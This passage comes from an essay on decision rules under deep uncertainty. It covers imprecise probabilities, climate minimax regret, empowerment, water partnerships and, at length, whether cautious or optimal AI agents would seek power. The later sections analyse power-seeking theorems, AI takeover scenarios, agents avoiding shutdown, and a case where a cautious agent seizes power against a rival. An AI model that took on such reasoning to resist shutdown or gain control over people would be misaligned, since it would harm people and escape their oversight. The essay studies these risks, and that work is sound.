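Now suppose there are still ten black and ten white marbles, ten to an urn, but nobody knows how they are divided. Before the coin toss, the chance of black is exactly one half, because any shortage of black marbles in one urn means an equal surplus in the other, so the bet is still worth 1. Once the person learns which urn the coin selected, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the expected value of the bet ranges from −1 to 3. Someone who judges by the worst probability refuses the bet and gets 0.

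This happens whichever urn the coin selects. The person can foresee it, so they would pay any amount less than 1 to avoid finding out. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld described similar cases in 2008. Philosophers call the effect dilation, because evidence turns a precise probability into a wide range.

The person could also solve the problem with a binding promise to bet no matter which urn the coin selects. The promise is worth 1, because the overall chance of black is still one half. Bradley and Steele compare this kind of reasoning to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew the sirens' song would make him jump overboard. He treated his later self as another person whose choices he could not control. A cautious agent with a range of probabilities may likewise pay to remove its own future options rather than keep them open.

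The same thing can happen to a committee. Suppose one member is sure all the black marbles are in the first urn, and another is sure they are in the second. Each would like to know which urn the coin has selected if she alone could then decide whether to bet. But if the committee refuses any bet that one member expects to lose, both know it will refuse once they learn which urn was selected, so both vote not to find out. A town council that expects a new study to divide it could have a similar reason to sign a contract before seeing the results.

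Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which rejects an option only if another is better under every probability in the set. They prove that this rule always allows looking at free evidence, though it sometimes allows avoiding it too. In the urn example, the first committee member values learning at anything from −0.5 to 1.5, depending on how the committee will bet afterward. Refusing to learn is worth 1 minus the price of staying ignorant. That value falls within the range, so the rule permits either choice.

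This keeps the agent from having to avoid information, but gives it no advice. Bradley and Steele accept this drawback and argue that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities does better. Critics can reasonably count the drawback in favor of precise probabilities. For planners who want to keep a range of probabilities, the most practical lesson is to decide in advance how they will respond to each result of a study. An agent that is certain to follow the plan that looked best beforehand has no reason to pay to avoid evidence, because it can always plan to ignore it.

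### Faster emission cuts across 100 models

The advice to keep options open does not settle how fast to cut carbon dioxide emissions, because both cutting and waiting have effects that cannot easily be undone. Money spent on replacing power stations is hard to recover, but carbon dioxide emitted during a delay stays in the atmosphere for a very long time.

In July 2026, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, applied minimax regret to this question. They built 100 combined models of the climate and the economy from published parts:

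- five scenarios for population, economic growth and emissions
- two climate models
- two versions of the cost of cutting emissions
- five estimates of the economic damage from warming

For each of 100 models, the paper calculated the path of emission cuts that would maximize expected welfare if that model were right. It then tested all 100 paths in all 100 models and selected the minimax regret path.

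The minimax regret path reaches zero net emissions in 2050. About 80 percent of the other candidates take longer, and 30 percent of all candidates take until after 2100. Rennels and colleagues also designed a path to maximize average welfare, treating every model as equally likely, and it reaches zero nearly 30 years after the minimax regret path. Peak warming under the minimax regret path averages 2.2°C and ranges from 1.8 to 2.6°C, depending on the model. Across all combinations of path and model, peak warming averages 2.6°C and reaches as much as 5°C.

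Rennels and colleagues attribute the faster cuts to the difference in regret between emitting too much and emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret is about 15 times as high. The worst cases mostly combine high-emissions scenarios with models in which warming permanently slows economic growth. The asymmetry remains at a higher discount rate.

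The comparison with equal weights is weaker evidence for the effect of caution than it looks. Rennels and colleagues also picked the candidate with the lowest average regret, and it too reaches zero emissions in 2050. The best possible welfare in each model does not depend on the path chosen, so minimizing average regret is the same as maximizing average welfare with equal weights. A planner who gave the 100 models equal weight and chose from the same 100 paths would therefore also reach zero in 2050. The 30-year difference is probably largely because Rennels and colleagues designed the equal-weights path freely instead of choosing it from those 100.

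The choice of models also affects the result. Both versions of the cost of cutting emissions come from one earlier model, and they differ mainly in whether large-scale carbon dioxide removal becomes possible after 2050 or after 2100. Rennels and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their analysis. Adding models in which rapid cuts are much more expensive could increase the regret from acting too fast.

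These results leave out option value, because every path is fixed from the start and nobody learns along the way. If policymakers could learn, the recommendation could change in either direction. They might wait for cheaper technology. Or they might cut emissions sooner, because they could relax the cuts if the damage proved small but could not quickly undo the warming if the damage proved large.

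## Is a flexible position a form of power?

A town with a wall it can raise, a reserve fund and two pump suppliers can cope with more futures than a town with none of these. In an everyday sense, it is more powerful. Whether other people should worry about that depends on what the town can do to them.

The philosophers Levinstein and Rushing (2023) ask this question about AI in *Robustness and Resource Control*. They examine a common argument for expecting a catastrophe: people will build machines that have goals and are smarter than their makers, these machines will seek power whatever their goals, and people will be unable to stop them. Levinstein and Rushing think the argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "power".

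### Three meanings of power

Resource control power is the ability to allocate or withhold resources that matter to people, or to direct what people do. The US president and the head of a large company both have a great deal of it. Controlling one of Jupiter's moons would not count, even if the moon were very useful to someone, because humanity's fate does not depend on it. A person who could become king of the world but chooses not to has some of this power, though less than an actual king.

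Goal-robust power is the ability to reach one's own goal in many different circumstances. If two people are taking a bus to the airport and only one has money for a taxi, that traveler has more goal-robust power, because she can switch to a taxi if the bus breaks down. A chess player who controls the center of the board also has it, since the position will help against moves she cannot yet foresee.

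What gives an agent this kind of power depends on the agent's goal and abilities. Money is little help to someone who wants to become a Catholic monk, and a car does not help someone who cannot drive get to work on time.

Goal-agnostic power, Levinstein and Rushing's remaining notion, is usefulness for many possible goals, as judged by an observer who does not know what the agent wants. The best-known theorems about power-seeking, which the next section covers, use a similar idea. Being president has only moderate goal-agnostic power, because it helps someone who wants to cut carbon emissions but hinders someone who wants to play professional baseball or avoid reporters. An easy $10 million has more, since most people would accept it, while many would refuse the presidency.

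According to Levinstein and Rushing, an agent with a distant goal will generally seek goal-robust power, because it cannot work out every step in advance. They allow exceptions, such as a gambler who prefers a fragile plan with a small chance of enormous success. But the danger to humanity comes mainly from resource control, so the argument for catastrophe needs a further reason to think that robust plans require controlling resources.

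### When does a robust plan require control?

Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to survive, or at least to leave a successor that shares the goal. The reason to seek money is weaker. A great mathematician who wants to prove theorems needs enough for food and shelter, and would take an extra $10 million if it were easy to get. But she may be unwilling to spend much of her life getting rich, because that would take time away from mathematics.

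Levinstein and Rushing expect a capable AI to reason in a similar way. To make robust plans, it has to judge where a plan is weak, work backward from its goal to the conditions the goal requires, and break those into smaller ones. It would then seek control over a resource only if its particular goal required that control.

Levinstein and Rushing give the example of an AI that calculates the digits of pi. People usually predict that it would seize silicon and chip factories to build more computers. Levinstein and Rushing suggest it might instead secure an economy that can produce chips, improve their design and survive environmental damage. Or it might fill the galaxy with engineered microbes that calculate pi, because these could survive disasters and rivals that would destroy ordinary computers.

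Microbes that can live in any environment could also live where people do, which makes this example less reassuring. An AI that buys chips needs little power over the people who make them, but one whose goal is for the chip industry to survive every possible future has a reason to influence trade policy, elections and wars. That would involve directing what people do, which counts as resource control under Levinstein and Rushing's definition.

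They also describe cases in which taking over the world might be among an AI's best plans. The AI might see people, or another AI they could build, as a threat to its survival, or it might need huge amounts of a material that people need too. But an AI with no body might depend on people for electricity and physical work, and it might have a simpler plan that leaves them alone.

Levinstein and Rushing conclude that people should be agnostic until they know an AI's goal and how it could reach that goal reliably. They personally estimate a 25 percent chance that an advanced artificial general intelligence, a system that surpasses people's cognitive abilities, will pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence. This is separate from the chance that such a system will seek goal-robust power, which they think is likely for nearly any distant goal. They did not calculate the 25 percent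 figure, so it mainly reflects their view that very high and very low estimates are both unreasonable.

### Measuring options in bits

Researchers who study artificial life and robots can quantify flexibility using "empowerment", a measure of how much influence an agent has over what it will later observe. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) give the example that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open. They see this as a general preference for being prepared, which empowerment is meant to capture.

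For an agent in situation s, the definition is:

empowerment(s) = the maximum over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here A is the agent's action or series of actions, S′ is what it observes afterward, and p(a) is the probability that it picks each action. I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much A reveals about S′. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions, so empowerment describes what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. According to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), an agent with perfect control over N distinguishable outcomes has log₂ N bits of empowerment.

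Suppose the coastal town has a sluice gate that can set the harbor to any of four water levels.

| How often the gate produces the chosen level | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| Always | 2 bits |
| 90% of the time, otherwise one of the other three at random | 1.4 bits |
| 70% of the time, otherwise one of the other three at random | 0.6 bits |
| 25% of the time, no better than chance | 0 bits |

The gate has four settings in every row, so having many options is not enough to give the town empowerment over the harbor. The town must also be able to see their effect. If nobody can measure the water level, the town's empowerment is zero until it installs a gauge.

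Empowerment differs from robustness. The high wall keeps the town dry in every future, but it adds no empowerment because it leaves the council nothing to decide later. The raisable wall adds up to one bit, for the choice between raising it and leaving it alone. An agent that maximized empowerment would prefer the raisable wall even if the high one were cheaper and safer. It would be following the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster's maxim, quoted in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), to always act to increase the total number of choices. A robust planner has no reason to want choices that do not help with the goal.

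### Does one agent's gain cost another?

In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) simulated two agents that each swing a pendulum, with an elastic tendon joining the pendulums' tips. Each agent tried to maximize its empowerment over its own pendulum's angle and treated the other's movements as noise. When the two were about equally strong, both could often balance upright, which gave both high empowerment. When one was much stronger, it usually held itself upright while the tendon held the weaker one down. The stronger agent generally had more empowerment this way than when both were upright, so it gained from dominating the other even though neither agent had that as a goal.

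When one agent instead worked to maximize the other's empowerment, the other could balance upright in many cases where it was too weak to do so alone.

Gains do not always come at someone else's expense. Shah and colleagues also simulated a flock of 125 agents that tend to copy their neighbors' direction. Under ordinary flocking, they all ended up heading the same way and lost most of their individual control. When each maximized its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. But when a flock of 100 served one chosen leader, the others lined up and gave up their freedom of direction so that the leader could move in the opposite direction.

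An assistant can also take options from a third person. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained simulated assistants to help a user in a small grid world that also contained a bystander. The assistants moved boxes that could block either person's way. Some maximized the user's empowerment, and others inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

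| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

More capable assistants did not always do more harm, and their objectives mattered most when they were most capable. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistants froze the bystander because they treated its movements as interference. Assistants that maximized the user's empowerment already assumed the bystander would move at random, so they had less reason to prevent its movements.

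These percentages include both cases where the assistant took options away and cases where it failed to provide them. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant learned to leave the box there because the user never needed to go to that corner. This counts as a loss for the bystander because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box, even though the bystander would have been just as trapped with no assistant at all.

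In another test, Yang and colleagues trained assistants to maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. The new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of the 106 layouts where the original had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. Someone has to decide how much the user should give up, and Yang and colleagues point out that there is no correct set of weights for the two people's empowerment.

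### Partners and neighbors in California

Water agencies face the same conflict when they build together. Hamilton, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Resilient water infrastructure partnerships in institutionally complex systems*, studied plans to enlarge a damaged canal in California's San Joaquin Valley and to store surplus water underground. A computer search tested about 300,000 possible partnerships among 40 local water providers, varying who joined, what they built and how they divided the costs. It kept the 270 that offered the best compromises.

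On average, these partnerships brought their members between 48 and 85 gigaliters of extra water a year. (A gigaliter is a million cubic meters, or about 811 acre-feet.) The effect on providers outside the partnership ranged from a gain of 31 gigaliters to a loss of 10. The partnerships that gained the most tended to take water from their neighbors as well as capture water that would otherwise have flowed out of the region.

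California law gives the neighbors some leverage. Many changes to how providers divert or store water must cause "no injury" to other holders of water rights, who can object in court or before a state board. When Hamilton and colleagues excluded partnerships that reduced the neighbors' total average supply, the largest possible gain for members fell by only 6 percent.

One 16-member partnership that did fairly well on every measure reduced its neighbors' supply by only half a gigaliter a year on average, but by 81 gigaliters in the worst of 79 simulated 30-year periods. Hamilton and colleagues expect that requiring protection for each neighbor, or in each period, would rule out many more designs. Legal protection also costs money. Earlier studies found that the modeling and legal work needed to approve transfers of water rights could double the transfers' total cost.

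Members can lose too, because they share the debt but some receive much less water for their money. In more than half of the partnerships with at least 24 members, at least one member paid over $1,000 per million liters of extra water, while providers in the region generally charge farmers $32 to $154. Members also depend on one another to carry out the agreement. Reed and Gold, who study cooperation between urban water utilities, warn that this dependence can worsen the supply and financial problems that led the utilities to cooperate.

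Becoming less dependent can also cause conflict. In 1995 a member of a water cooperative in southern California announced that it would buy some water from an outside source. *Conflict and Cooperation Within an Organization* (Zetland, 2008) recounts that other members objected, and that after lawsuits and lobbying it took $235 million of taxpayers' money to bring about "peace of a sort". A second supplier makes a utility's plan more robust without giving it direct control over anyone. But it can leave the other members worse off, for example if they have to cover more of the cost of shared pipes, and it weakens any hold they had over the utility.

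### Which precautions reduce what others can do?

A precaution is more likely to restrict other people if it ties up something scarce or works by changing their behavior. In the airport example, suppose the bus breaks down on 10 percent of days, both travelers now have taxi money, and the only taxi has room for one. If each gets the taxi on half of those days, each reaches the airport on 95 percent of days overall. If one pays the driver to wait for her every morning, she gets there every day, but the other traveler gets there on only 90 percent of days. With plenty of taxis, both could always get there.

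The main precautions that robust planners use can each be harmless or restrictive:

| Precaution | Little effect on others | Restricts others |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Keeping a spare pump | Putting the region's only builder on permanent standby |
| Reserves | Saving money | Holding back water in a drought |
| Diversifying | Buying from two suppliers | Buying up all the suppliers |
| Monitoring | Reading a tide gauge | Tracking residents who oppose the wall |
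| Revisable plans | Laying wide foundations | Gaining authority to clear homes at short notice |
| Shaping | Developing stronger concrete | Pressing officials not to cancel the wall |

Shaping actions restrict others most often, but not always. Research that makes a wall less likely to crack, for example, shapes the future without changing anyone's mind. Persuasion is less worrying than coercion if people can hear the other side and refuse.

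Revisable plans are the easiest to misjudge because they give flexibility to whoever may revise them while leaving the people who live under them with less certainty, as happened to Nevada on the Colorado River. In terms of empowerment, one party's freedom to act adds noise to the other party's control over its own future. Advance notice and fixed limits on revisions reduce this noise but also remove some of the flexibility that made the plan attractive.

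### Can a harmless reserve turn into control?

The best argument that a flexible position can be a form of power starts from the fact that most resources are limited. Suppose a valley has 100 units of water a year, and a company keeps some in reserve while everyone else needs 80 in total. The company can keep 10 units without harming anyone, but if it keeps 30, the others are 10 units short and the company decides who gets help. It has this power even if it doesn't want it or use it.

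A reserve can also give its holder control over others without growing. If a drought cuts the valley's supply to 85 units and the company still claims 20, the other users are 15 units short. Reserves are most valuable when things go wrong, which is often when other people need the same resource.

Deep uncertainty makes the problem worse, because a planner who cannot say how bad a drought might be has no obvious point at which to stop saving. A planner also cannot predict what other people will do, so an agent that is strong enough can make its own plan safer by limiting what they can do, as the stronger pendulum did.

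Much depends on where the reserve comes from. If the company fills it in wet years with water that would otherwise run out to sea, it gains leverage over its neighbors in a drought, since it can refuse to sell or name its price. But they are no worse off than if it had saved nothing, and they may be able to buy some of the water.

Reserves also cost money to keep, and each addition usually helps less than the one before, as with the army's third and fourth radios. Someone with a limited goal, like the mathematician, soon has better things to do than save more. Hoarding provokes others to sue, ration supplies or build their own reserves, any of which could leave the company less secure.

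These restraints weaken as the reserve's holder becomes stronger. Storage costs mean little to a very rich agent, and lawsuits do not deter one that can ignore the courts. If adding to its reserves cost almost nothing, even an agent with a modest goal might keep doing so to remove the last small risk of failure. Large reserves are therefore safest when someone other than their holder can limit them, as a legislature can limit an army by controlling its budget.

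## Would an AI that follows these rules tend to seek power?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued for it in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its usual form in 2012. Bostrom's list of these means was survival, keeping one's present goals, clearer thinking, better technology and more resources. Survival, for example, is useful even to an AI that only wants to fetch coffee, because it cannot fetch coffee after someone switches it off. Later writers added power, which covers most of Bostrom's list.

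Researchers have since proved theorems that support parts of the thesis and can be used to check whether a cautious decision rule would strengthen or weaken the tendency to seek power.

### Two doors

Suppose an AI agent has to choose between two doors. The first leads to outcome a, and the second leads to a further choice among b, c and d. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals can still list the 24 ways it might rank the four outcomes. Outcome a comes first in 6 of them, so an agent that goes for its favorite outcome takes the second door in the other 18. This is true even if the agent doesn't like having choices, because the second door leads to more of the outcomes it might want.

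*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved general results of this kind. It models the world as a finite set of states. Each action moves the agent to a new state with a known probability, and a reward function gives every state a number. An optimal agent collects as much reward as possible over time.

They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

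power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of [V(s, R) − R(s)]

V(s, R) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s if its reward function is R, and γ sets how much it values later rewards relative to earlier ones. The formula leaves out the reward for being in s because the agent can no longer control it. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1 and the four outcomes are permanent, the first door leads to a power of 1/2. The second leads to a power of 3/4, which is the average value of the highest of three such numbers.

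"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" bases its claim about "most" reward functions on counting the ways to rearrange which states get which rewards. If the possibilities one action leads to include a relabeled copy of the possibilities another leads to, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favor the first action as favor the second. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, so agents that maximize their average reward tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favor staying away from the ghosts, although few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

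These theorems cover only agents that act optimally in finite worlds they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but do not prove it.

### Why an agent need not be optimal

Real AI systems are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

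In the two-door example, take any ranking that puts a first. Swapping a with b in the ranking sends the agent through the second door to get b, and swapping a with c or d works the same way. Each of the 6 rankings that favor the first door therefore produces 3 that favor the second, and no ranking turns up twice. Turner and Tadepalli prove the general version. If n such swaps are available, and they never produce the same goal twice, then within any group of rearranged goals:

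number favoring the larger set ≥ n × number favoring the smaller set

Here 18 = 3 × 6. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that always takes the first door, whatever its goal, because that agent is not retargetable.

An agent must also be competent to be retargetable. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game full of traps, an early learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so no reward for treasure elsewhere can change what it does. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores far better and can learn to go after many different things. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that as training methods improve, they will become more retargetable and so more often produce agents that seek power.

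Their paper shows that seven ways of deciding have the tendency:

- choosing an option if it is among the best
- choosing at random among equally good best options
- choosing the worst option
- choosing better options with higher probability
- drawing a few options at random and taking the best of them
- satisficing, by choosing at random among options that are good enough
- quantilizing, by choosing at random from a top fraction, such as the best tenth

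A further theorem covers any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. The worst-case and minimax regret rules are not on the list and do not meet this condition. But the proof uses expected utility mainly to ensure that relabeling the outcomes, along with the goals and options, changes nothing about the decision except the labels. Both cautious rules also have this property, so the same argument works for them. In the two-door example nothing is uncertain, so an agent following either rule goes for its favorite outcome, which is behind the second door in 18 of the 24 rankings.

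It is less clear whether satisficers tend to seek power. Suppose three of the four outcomes are good enough, so a is acceptable in 18 of the 24 rankings. A satisficer that picks at random among acceptable outcomes still leans toward the second door, because at least two of them are always behind it. A satisficer that checks the first door first and stops at the first acceptable option takes the first door in those 18 rankings. Robust planners that settle for "good enough" therefore lose the tendency only if they also stop searching once they find an acceptable option.

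### When someone else makes the later choice

In these theorems, the observer does not know what the agent wants, but the agent knows its own goal and how the world works. Thorstad (2024) points out in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the count of rearranged goals does not affect the agent's behavior, since the agent acts on the goals it has. Under deep uncertainty, by contrast, the agent itself does not know what its actions will lead to.

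To add that kind of uncertainty to the example, suppose the second door still leads to b, c or d, but chance or another party picks which. The agent values the four outcomes at 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, from best to worst. The table shows how many of the 24 possible rankings lead the agent to take the second door.

| Who picks among b, c and d | Expected utility, equal odds | Minimax regret | Worst-case rule |
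|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Chance or someone else | 12 | 12 | 6 |

An agent following the worst-case rule treats the second door as if it led to the worst of b, c and d. It chooses that door only if a is worse than all three, which happens in 6 rankings. The other two rules now favor each door equally often. Having more outcomes behind a door makes it more attractive only to an agent that will get to choose among them.

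This could make a cautious AI less ambitious, since many ways of gaining influence lead into situations that other people partly control. But an agent is often in such a situation already. Suppose it has gone through the second door and can give up points to make the choice itself. Averaged over the 24 rankings, an agent following the worst-case rule would give up as many as 2.5 points, the whole gap between the best and the worst of the three outcomes. An agent following either of the other rules would give up at most 1.25. So the caution that keeps an agent away from choices it doesn't control also makes it willing to give up twice as much to control those it can't avoid. The next section covers whether a cautious AI would defer or take over when the other party is a person.

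### Useful to have and worth pursuing

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, separates two claims that Bostrom conflated. One is that power or money would be useful to an agent if it had them. The other is that pursuing them would be rational, which also depends on the time and resources required, the chance of failure and what else the agent could do instead. An AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources first, because that would delay the delivery.

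To test the second claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires and asks which choices expected utility theory would favor. Gallow finds weak biases toward leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and having more choices later. They are weak in the sense that the agent is more likely to pick such an option than if all the available options were equally likely, but may still be unlikely to pick it. Gallow finds no such bias toward survival, self-improvement or resources.

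A small case shows the bias against chance. An agent that maximizes expected utility can choose a for certain, b for certain, or an even gamble between c and d. If the four outcomes are again worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, the gamble is the best option in only 4 of the 24 rankings and ties for best in another 4. It would be best in 8 if the three options were best equally often. A gamble mixes good results with bad ones, so it is rarely the best of several options. The bias disappears when the agent can choose only between a and the gamble. An agent following the worst-case rule avoids gambles far more strongly, even with only two options, as the second door showed.

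Having more choices is not the same as having more power over people, and it can have drawbacks. Gallow notes that choosing takes longer and that people with fewer options may become resentful. Another of the three biases is in dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin (2024) goes further in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that two leading accounts of what it means to "promote" a goal undermine the alarming conclusions people draw from the thesis.

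### What the counting leaves out

People who cite the theorems as evidence of a catastrophe need a much stronger conclusion, namely that agents want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad would find more money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because the welfare of others, fairness and the law matter too.

Thorstad also challenges the counting itself, with an example in which engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. In the two-door example, this is like replacing a with nine different dreams. The first door would then lead to 9 of the 12 possible outcomes, and by the same counting most agents would choose it and never come out.

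Defenders of the theorems can accept this result, but then engineers have an easy way to make agents harmless. Or they can say that a clever agent would see that the dreams are all much alike. But then the number of states never mattered, and we can infer little about how agents will regard shutdown from the fact that it is only one state. A similar problem arose when we gave every future equal weight, and splitting one future into three changed the town's choice of wall.

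The second answer seems better, and it preserves part of the argument. A running agent's options differ in ways that matter to many goals, unlike nine ways of counting sheep. But counting states cannot show which differences matter to the agents that people will actually build, so someone has to show that another way.

Engineers also do not choose goals at random. Thorstad gives the example of someone who meets an old lady and can help, rob, insult or murder her. If the values a decent person places on these acts were shuffled among them, most of the possible results would favor a harmful act, but that is no reason to expect a decent person to commit one. The theorems show that choosing an AI's goals takes some care. They do not show how hard it is to choose them well, and Thorstad complains that people who use the theorems to predict disaster tend to assume the answer.

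Caution might be one of the remedies. An earlier theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares concerns an agent that divides resources among regions of the universe. The agent strips resources from any region it doesn't care about whenever it can use them elsewhere, and from a region it cares about a little when the gain elsewhere is large enough. Thorstad replies that designers could make the agent care more about the region where people live. They could also make it averse to risk or cap its utility, so that taking from one region to enrich another becomes less attractive.

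An upper limit makes enormous gains less attractive. Risk aversion is less dependable because it also makes an agent willing to give up more for control. If the people in a region might do something the agent regards as a disaster, a risk-averse agent could have more reason to interfere with them than one that only compares average results.

### How much can power-seeking predict?

Tarsney (2025) gives a more favorable assessment in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finding some truth in instrumental convergence but doubting that it predicts much in most situations. Tarsney treats a position as more powerful if an agent there can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities for those outcomes. If one position allows everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, the agent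 is almost certain to choose it.

Both results assume an agent that maximizes expected utility. They also cover fewer cases than they may seem to, since most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. The proof uses two kinds of power that are hard to compare. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out one, leaving the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. The table shows the chance of a good outcome for two kinds of agent.

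| Power | Three outcomes good, one bad | One outcome good, three bad |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | 100% | 33% |
| Boost | 83% | 50% |

Tarsney calls the first kind of agent "easy to please" and the second "hard to please". An easy-to-please agent prefers the veto and a hard-to-please agent prefers the boost, so neither power is greater for every agent.

An agent that follows the worst-case rule would choose the veto under all 24 strict rankings, because a boost still leaves some chance of the agent's worst outcome. Cautious agents would therefore mainly want the power to prevent things. That power is often modest. A lock, for example, prevents theft without giving its owner much control over anyone. But preventing every disaster that other people might cause could require a great deal of control over what they do.

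The thesis predicts more when an agent has a real chance at absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever its goal, an agent that maximizes expected utility could do no better than absolute power, and nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Tarsney thinks the thesis may predict rather little in a world with many strong parties, where even the most powerful cannot hope to come close to absolute power and trying is dangerous. But he adds that even a 50 percent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

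Attempts to gain power can fail, and cautious agents may respond to that risk very differently from others. Suppose an agent's present position is worth 0.5, a stronger position is worth 0.75, and a failed attempt to reach it leaves the agent with 0. An agent that maximizes expected utility makes the attempt if the chance of failure is below one third, while an agent that follows the worst-case rule doesn't make it if there is any chance of failure.

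This restraint depends on the agent's present position being safe. If a rival might destroy the agent while it does nothing, staying put could also leave it with 0. The worst case is then the same either way, so it no longer gives the agent a reason to hold back. If the agent could gain power without any risk in the attempt, and this would certainly remove the rival, the worst-case rule requires the agent to take that power. A cautious AI is therefore likely to be most restrained when it believes nothing terrible will happen if it leaves things alone.

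### Would a capable AI be cautious in this way?

All of this may be irrelevant if highly capable agents end up maximizing expected utility. There is a well-known argument that they will, because agents that don't can be led into choices that guarantee a loss.

Minimax regret gives a simple example. An agent can hold one of three contracts, whose value in dollars depends on which of three futures occurs:

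| Contract | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 10 |

In a choice between A and B, the agent's maximum regret is $10 if it picks A and $20 if it picks B, so it prefers A. By the same rule, it prefers B to C and C to A. If it starts with B, a trader can charge it $1 to switch to A, another $1 to switch to C, and a third to switch back to B, leaving it with the contract it began with and $3 less.

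The worst-case rule avoids this trap because it scores each contract on its lowest value. But an agent that assumes the least favorable probabilities can pay to avoid free information, as in the urn example, and a clever opponent could charge it for that too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2015 that optimization would penalize such losses and so eliminate the agents that suffer them. Tarsney, whose theorems assume expected utility, is skeptical of such arguments and cites critiques by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales.

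One answer is that an agent can look ahead. If it knows that all three contracts will be on offer and compares them together, each has a largest regret of $20, so it has no reason to pay for any switch. It only loses money if it considers each trade separately and forgets the options it has already given up. Looking ahead is only a partial solution, because the agent has to stick to its plan when a tempting trade arrives and may not know which trades are coming.

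The argument also works only if somebody offers the system the right trades in the right order. Training will remove a weakness only if it lowers the system's performance during training, and many AI systems may never encounter such a trader in training. A system used for trading will encounter many, so the pressure toward maximizing expected utility is probably stronger for it than for a system that plans flood walls.

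Avoiding guaranteed losses is also weaker evidence of good decision-making than it seems. An agent can prevent the trader from exploiting it by adopting any single set of probabilities and sticking to it, however badly they fit the world. Under deep uncertainty, such an agent might be consistent but repeatedly wrong. An AI's designers could reasonably accept a small risk of exploitation to protect against that.

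Even if the argument succeeds, capable agents won't necessarily be bold. An agent that maximizes expected utility hedges whenever it considers the bad outcomes bad enough. In the version of the two-door example where chance picks among b, c and d with equal odds, if the agent values its outcomes at 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0, three are fine and one is a disaster. It then takes the second door in only 6 of the 24 rankings, as an agent following the worst-case rule would. If the values are 1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0, it takes the second door in 18, because a one-in-three chance of the best outcome is worth more to it than the certainty of any other.

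The name of an AI's decision rule therefore helps only a little in predicting whether the AI will seek power. It is more useful to know which outcomes the AI would count as disasters and whether it expects people to cause them.

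## Would a cautious AI defer to people or override them?

People who run AI systems want to be able to stop them. In the two-door example, an agent following the worst-case rule usually avoided leaving a choice to someone else, which suggests that a cautious AI might resist being stopped. But an agent that is unsure whether its plan is good has a reason to let people check it.

### The off-switch game

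Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied this conflict with a simple model. A robot is meant to do what is best for a person, but it is unsure how much a certain action is worth to her. It has three choices:

- act without asking, which may turn out well or badly
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- tell the person its plan and let her either permit it or switch the robot off

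Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −5. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 on average. If the person always judges correctly, she permits the good action and stops the bad one. Deferring to her is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, so the robot does better by leaving its off switch alone.

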